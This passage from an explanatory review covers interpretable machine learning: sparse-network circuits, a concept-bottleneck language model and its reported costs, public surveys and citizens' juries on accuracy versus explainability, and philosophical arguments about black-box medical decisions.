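A person can follow these steps without a calculator. The bracket circuit was a harder test of understanding, because it let the researchers predict mistakes. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens would have an average of 0.2, and the network would correctly close it with two brackets. If the same list were stretched to 40 tokens, the average would fall to 0.05, and the network would use only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete network fails on long lists in this way. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting stray open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense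 networks of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

Gao's team analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these differed in how cleanly they separated from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The team thought the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

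### A measured frontier

When the total number of weights, including zeros, stayed the same, making a network sparser shrank its circuits but raised its loss on ordinary code. The resulting curve shows capability falling as interpretability rises. Unlike DARPA's graph, this curve has measurements on both axes, but it covers only small networks of one design.

Widening the networks improved the whole trade-off curve, so a wider network could have both smaller circuits and a lower loss. A wider network can spread the same number of non-zero weights over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer. The trade-off in this experiment therefore holds for a network of a given size, but a developer can offset it by using a larger one.

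Sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and save little work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues consider sparse networks unlikely ever to match the leading models. They also struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while even a fairly small modern language model has several billion.

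The researchers tried to avoid this drawback by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to the signal for colons had a weaker effect. Both networks had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

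### One weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, whether a short description of when a weight matters could hold across all the text a network handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the predictions changed most. They then had a commercial language model write 100 candidate rules based on those passages, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one consists of letters".

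To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the damage. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little. If it recovers 10 per cent, the rule's score is the lower of 80 and 100 − 10, which is 80. A rule passes with a score of at least 75 if it applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a rule that applied to every token would get a perfect score.

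The researchers tested one of Gao's sparse networks, a sparse and a dense network of the same design trained on simple stories, and the ordinary dense network Pythia-70m. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights whose best rule passed.

| Network | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse network | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
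| Stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse networks do better on every test, and the contrast is greatest on the strictest one. Descriptions can easily mislead: 12 per cent of the weights in Pythia-70m had a rule that fitted the text it came from, but almost none of these rules held up reliably. For the sparse networks, the paper's headline range is 12 to 31 per cent, but the strict results are 9.6 and 15.0 per cent.

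Even in the best network, only 15 per cent of the non-zero weights had a short description that passed reliably. Among the weights that affect the loss most, about a quarter did. A rule for when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight contributes in those cases.

### A concept layer on a large network

Guide Labs left the network dense and tried to make its last step readable. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to text. Every result below comes from the company's own tests.

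Before training, a labelling program tagged more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of 33,732 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". For each position in a text, the network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights for that token, W_y, and adding up the products. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

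h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts, the ones in the library. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of unknown concepts, of which the model learned 101,196 during training without anyone naming them. The residual, r, is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

The split is exact, so a user can see how much each concept added to any token's score. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

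To measure how much of a prediction runs through concepts, Guide Labs computes

concept share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |r·W_y|)

For Steerling-8B, the average concept share is 87.6 per cent. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it does not measure how much of a score a person can interpret. If known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual contributed 1, 6 and 1 to a score, the concept share would be 87.5 per cent, but known concepts would supply only an eighth of the score. The share also uses absolute values, so it does not reflect cancellation. Contributions of 5, −5 and 1 give a concept share of 91 per cent, even though the known and unknown concepts cancel out and the residual accounts for the entire score.

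Because of the residual, the three parts always add up to h. In normal use, the output step therefore receives exactly the numbers that the network produced, including any information that the concepts miss. The pressure to use concepts comes from training, which rewards correct concept labels and randomly removes part of the residual.

Guide Labs tested a stricter version without a residual on a smaller model of about 1.5 billion weights. Its loss was much higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with the residual and 25 per cent for guessing. The company decided that this drop in performance was too large and kept the residual. The finished design therefore gives up little performance partly because it includes a channel that nobody can interpret,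 and even the stricter version could use unnamed concepts.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance at different scales, Guide Labs trained language models with and without it. Some predict the next token, and others are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, like Steerling-8B. When the best loss for a given amount of compute C is modeled as proportional to C^a, adding the layer changed the exponent a from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

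The extra loss from the concept layer shrank in these experiments, because loss fell faster with the layer than without it. Guide Labs describes the extra loss as a small, fixed offset and "not a scaling tax", but the different exponents mean that it is not strictly fixed. The company attributes the shrinkage to the size of the concept library, which does not change with the size of the network. The concept layer makes up about 89 per cent of the weights in its smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B.

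This is good evidence that the performance penalty does not grow over the range tested. The report describes that range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists differ by a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and it was not compared with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer. Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 10 per cent lower than predicted.

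Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B on seven benchmarks with six open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. The right-hand column leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
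| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The six other models average 57.8. Steerling-8B scores about 11 per cent lower, close to the company's figure of roughly 10 per cent. This is a respectable result, since the other models' developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing. But Steerling-8B beats the two weakest models only because of mathematics, and it is behind all six on the other five tests. Its score on a test of school arithmetic problems rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after the company added more mathematics and code to the data late in training.

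The comparison cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data, computing power and design. Some of Steerling's performance deficits clearly have other causes. During the main training run, its score on a general-knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak, which the company traced to a schedule that masked too many tokens. A fair estimate would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same text without the concept layer.

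### Objections to the concept layer

Concept leakage, a problem for concept bottlenecks in image models, can also occur in text. Guide Labs acknowledges this and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's unknown concepts have no names. As in image models, the step that predicts the concepts is still a black box, here with billions of weights.

One can test whether the model uses its concepts by strengthening one, which is called steering, and checking whether the text changes accordingly. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Steered text scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance to the concept and writing quality, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Further training that included such interventions raised the steering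 score to 1.15. The named concepts therefore influence the output, but steering controls it no better than prompting does.

In August 2026, Guide Labs claimed in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* that larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and separate known from unknown concepts more cleanly, while more training data brings each concept closer to its human label. The company presents this as evidence against the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But all its measures concern the concept layer. The network that feeds this layer also grows with the model, and none of the measures tests whether anyone understands that network. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research in general, and a high concept share could easily create such confidence.

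### Different things called interpretable

Gao and colleagues found that making a network of a given size more interpretable reduces its capability, while Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves with scale. These results are compatible because Gao's team counts the connections needed for a chosen task, and Guide Labs measures how well a layer of concepts works. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B might do badly on the first measure, since its main network is dense, and the second doesn't apply to Gao's networks, which have no concept layer.

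Neither measure establishes simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through the model's whole computation by hand. A person can do this for the quotation circuit, but that circuit only chooses between two kinds of quotation mark at a point where the researchers already know that a string must close. To predict the next token of an arbitrary program, the person would also need to know which circuits are active and how they combine. Steerling-8B still performs billions of multiplications for each prediction before its concept layer adds anything up.

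A reader also cannot work out the answer from the concept layer alone. When a user asked Steerling-8B whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model recommended spreading the risk. The concepts that contributed most to part of its answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe the topic and style, which a reader can already see in the answer. They do not show whether the model advised for or against buying a single stock, or why.

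As of 2026, people cannot rely on the steps a language model writes down to show how it reached its answer. Guide Labs cites studies from 2023 to 2025 on reasoning that sounds plausible but does not reflect the computation behind the answer, and notes that standard training does nothing to make the written reasoning match that computation.

The bracket experiment comes closest to the tests researchers have used to measure how well people understand simpler models. Gao's team used the circuit to predict correctly how the network would behave on unfamiliar inputs. But the team had analysed the circuit themselves, and their predictions concerned a single behaviour of a small network trained on Python code.

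## Surveys and arguments about giving up accuracy

In image recognition, language tasks and some tabular data problems, the best black-box models still predict better than any known interpretable model. Anyone who chooses an interpretable model for these tasks accepts more errors, which usually harm somebody else, such as a patient or a loan applicant. Several research teams have therefore asked the public whether they would prefer accuracy or interpretability.

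### Wanting an explanation and paying for one

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the early studies, participants did not have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation. In one, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important". Another 84 people rated explanations as 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when the system allocated something scarce, such as a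 vaccine in short supply.

The researchers then gave models with stated accuracies between 60 and 90 per cent to 261 Americans. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72.

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. A sample of 112 people and a representative sample of 1,344 both leaned towards accuracy. The preference was stronger when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explanations most. These shifts were tiny in the larger sample.

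The overall preference was also mild. In both samples the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many answers must have favoured explanation. The slider is a poor model of a real decision, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless even if people can explain it well. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have pushed people towards accuracy.

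### Two citizens' juries

The people in those studies answered online and had little background. By contrast, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who broadly resembled the English population.

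The jurors compared three systems. An expert system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as the human expert and showed which variables mattered, but not how they affected its decisions. A deep-learning system was more accurate than the human expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

| Scenario | Expert system | Random forest | Deep learning |
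|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, jurors thought that patients mainly needed a correct decision. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, and thought that a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and hoped that an explanation would help offenders change.

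Some of the difference between settings may come from the witnesses. In the medical sessions, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors. In the other sessions, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. The juries also disagreed about recruitment, with 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry choosing the random forest and the Manchester jury splitting evenly among the three systems.

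Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they presented jurors with an assumed conflict between accuracy and explanation, and that they chose the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, not necessarily to match real systems. Jurors were most willing to give up accuracy in predicting rearrest, where they would probably have to give up the least, because short rule lists and small trees do about as well as more complex models at that task.

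### How the question shapes the answer

When people are asked about explanations alone, they can ask for both an explanation and an accurate system. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the survey had not asked them to give up any accuracy for it. When a researcher presents the trade-off as a fact, participants cannot answer that a better-made model might offer both. They must decide how many errors to accept in exchange for an explanation, and many treat accuracy as a proxy for a good outcome.

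Their answer then depends on the options. In a choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between imaginary systems that differ in several attributes, and researchers estimate how much each level of an attribute adds to a system's appeal, called its utility. The usual summary is

importance of an attribute = (utility of its best level − utility of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all attributes)

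Suppose that each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.05 to someone and an explanation is worth 1. If the systems range from 60 to 100 per cent accuracy, accuracy contributes 40 × 0.05 = 2, and its importance is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 per cent. If they range from 85 to 95 per cent, accuracy contributes 0.5 and its importance falls to 33 per cent, even though the person's tastes are the same.

This helps to explain a survey result from Singapore that seems to contradict the juries. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 596 people to choose among hypothetical hospital systems. Explainability had an importance of 27.7 per cent in their choices, and the quality of the system's suggestions only about 9 per cent. But the worst quality on offer was "as good as a doctor's", while the worst explanation was none. The jurors' least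 accurate system was worse than an expert, so they had more to lose by choosing it.

Patients in other surveys also favoured explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability an importance of 26.6 per cent and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 per cent. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covered more than 13,800 patients in 43 countries. According to Toh and colleagues, about 70 per cent of them preferred explainable AI even if it meant losing some accuracy.

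Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments. Effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 situations the studies covered. Only 11 studies included explainability. It ranked first in one, from South Africa, which did not include effectiveness, and last in another, from China. Zhang and colleagues warn that testing an attribute over a narrow range of levels can make it look unimportant.

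These surveys show that people want explanations and that many would give them up for a large enough gain in accuracy, but they don't establish how large the gain must be. A hospital choosing between a good additive model and boosted trees commonly faces a difference of one or two points of AUC, so it can learn little from how people choose between complete accuracy and none.

### The argument from unexplained treatments

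The philosopher Alex John London defends putting accuracy first in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Patients benefit when a diagnosis is right or a treatment works, whether or not anyone can explain why.
2. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, and doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.
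3. Doctors are right to do so when tests have shown that the treatment works.
4. Tests can show in the same way that a black box is accurate.
5. To reject the more accurate model because nobody can explain it therefore harms patients for the sake of a standard that medicine does not apply elsewhere.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A drug trial gives the drug to a random group of patients and compares their outcomes with those of patients who didn't get it, whereas the usual test of a model only checks its predictions against records of past care. The pneumonia models passed that test, although following them would have endangered patients with asthma.

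London can answer that hospitals should use a black box only for tasks on which they have properly tested it, in a trial if necessary. That would meet the objection, but it makes the black box more expensive. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, while a model may need a new test whenever the patients or equipment change.

Nussberger and colleagues describe another risk, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, where answers are gained at the expense of understanding. A drug with an unknown mechanism can have dangerous side effects when taken with another drug. Similarly, if one black box diagnoses patients and another allocates a scarce treatment, testing them separately may miss errors that arise when they are used together.

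### Who has to prove the advantage

Rudin reaches the opposite conclusion from London in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

1. A wrong decision about bail, parole or medical treatment can do serious harm.
2. Models contain errors that test scores do not reveal, because the data are faulty or someone has entered a number wrongly.
3. People can find and challenge such errors much more easily if they can follow the model itself. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe it.
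4. An interpretable model is often just as accurate.
5. For high-stakes decisions, the burden of proof therefore lies with whoever wants to use a black box.

She proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

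She replies that London assumes interpretability requires giving up accuracy, when often it does not. A doctor may reasonably prescribe a drug with an unknown mechanism when nothing else works as well, but that is no reason to prefer it to an equally effective one whose mechanism is known.

A defender of London can reply that the ability to check a model matters only if it prevents more harm than the lost accuracy causes. Suppose a black box misdiagnoses 100 patients in a thousand and an interpretable model misdiagnoses 120. Doctors who use the interpretable model must then correct 20 more mistakes than they introduce to match the black box used alone. In the apartment experiments, people who used an interpretable model would have done better, on average, by accepting its predicted price unchanged.

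Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, consider whether an expert with an interpretable model could outperform a more accurate black box. They doubt that existing studies support this, but point out that most participants were not experts and had never used the model before, so an experienced radiologist might do much better.

London and Rudin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rudin's stricter rule applies only when an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, while London's argument assumes the black box is more accurate. Both should be able to accept Rudin's milder rule, since London cannot show that patients would lose accuracy until someone has measured the difference. If the black box is still more accurate after a serious attempt to build an interpretable model that matches it, Rudin's stricter rule does not forbid using it, and the decision depends on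 how many errors people would catch.

### When the choice is not hard

According to Grote and Buchholz, most philosophers who write about machine learning think that only moral or social values can settle how much accuracy to give up. They argue that knowledge of the task is sometimes enough. On their definition, a trade-off requires two conditions:

- The two aims conflict, so that nobody can satisfy both at once.
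- The choice is hard, because each option is better in some relevant respect and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

If the purpose of a model is well specified, they argue, one of these conditions often fails.

The conflict between accuracy and interpretability can disappear on tabular data with meaningful columns, where interpretable models may match the best black boxes. Grote and Buchholz use the COMPAS score as their example, but it is a weak one because experts designed it by hand. The choice is also easier when one aim clearly matters more. Grote and Buchholz's main case is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Accuracy comes first there for now, because scientists can treat the predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, and nobody yet understands protein folding well enough to offer a serious alternative. Researchers may later learn which parts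 of such a system matter and build a simpler one, but nobody has yet done this for AlphaFold.

Medical images are a harder case because doctors need accurate predictions and need to know when to distrust them. Grote and Buchholz point to prototype networks for mammograms, which reduce the conflict between accuracy and interpretability but are still slightly less accurate than the best models. They concede that these are still deep networks and are interpretable only in a looser sense.

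Specifying the purpose can itself require a moral judgement. In the criminal-justice scenario, some jurors wanted above all to identify people who would reoffend, which favours accuracy, while others wanted to help offenders reform, which favours explanation. Once the police have chosen an aim, the choice of model may be easy, but they cannot use knowledge of machine learning to decide which aim to choose. Grote and Buchholz allow that some cases may still need moral values. They also leave out language models and other foundation models, because it is unclear what accuracy means for a system trained on much of the internet.

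### Paying in expert time

If specialists can make an interpretable model as accurate as a black box, the drawback is the extra work required. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe the trade-off this way, as one between interpretability and the specialist work needed to set up the model. The cost of that work is easier to justify when it is spread over many decisions. If the extra work costs £200,000, a bank that scores a million applicants pays 20 pence per applicant, while a clinic with 2,000 patients pays £100 per patient.

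Doboszewski and Elder's example is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes from sparse, noisy data. Its image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from 2017 data appeared in 2019, and an image of the same black hole from 2018 data appeared in 2024. The telescopes observe for only about a week a year, but a planned expansion would raise this to about three months and later to the whole year. Neural networks could help prevent a large backlog. Not all of the delay is due to interpretability, because the existing methods also need a lot of computing and some black holes are harder to image than others.

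Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method here without examining its inner workings, under certain conditions. Its training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their design choices may introduce. They should first test the method on cases where other methods have already given results. In other cases, they should believe its results only if independent methods agree. A case from cosmology shows the danger of narrow training data. Neural networks could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent, but failed on galaxies from a different simulation program.

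A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images shows how such checks can work. Volunteers marked asteroid trails in part of the archive, and astronomers used the marked trails to train a neural network. It found 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. The false alarms did little harm because people checked the candidates before relying on them.

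Doboszewski and Elder accept that interpretable models are preferable in settings such as criminal sentencing, where people may have a right to know the reasons for a decision. The astronomers could also check their results by looking again at each trail, but a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.
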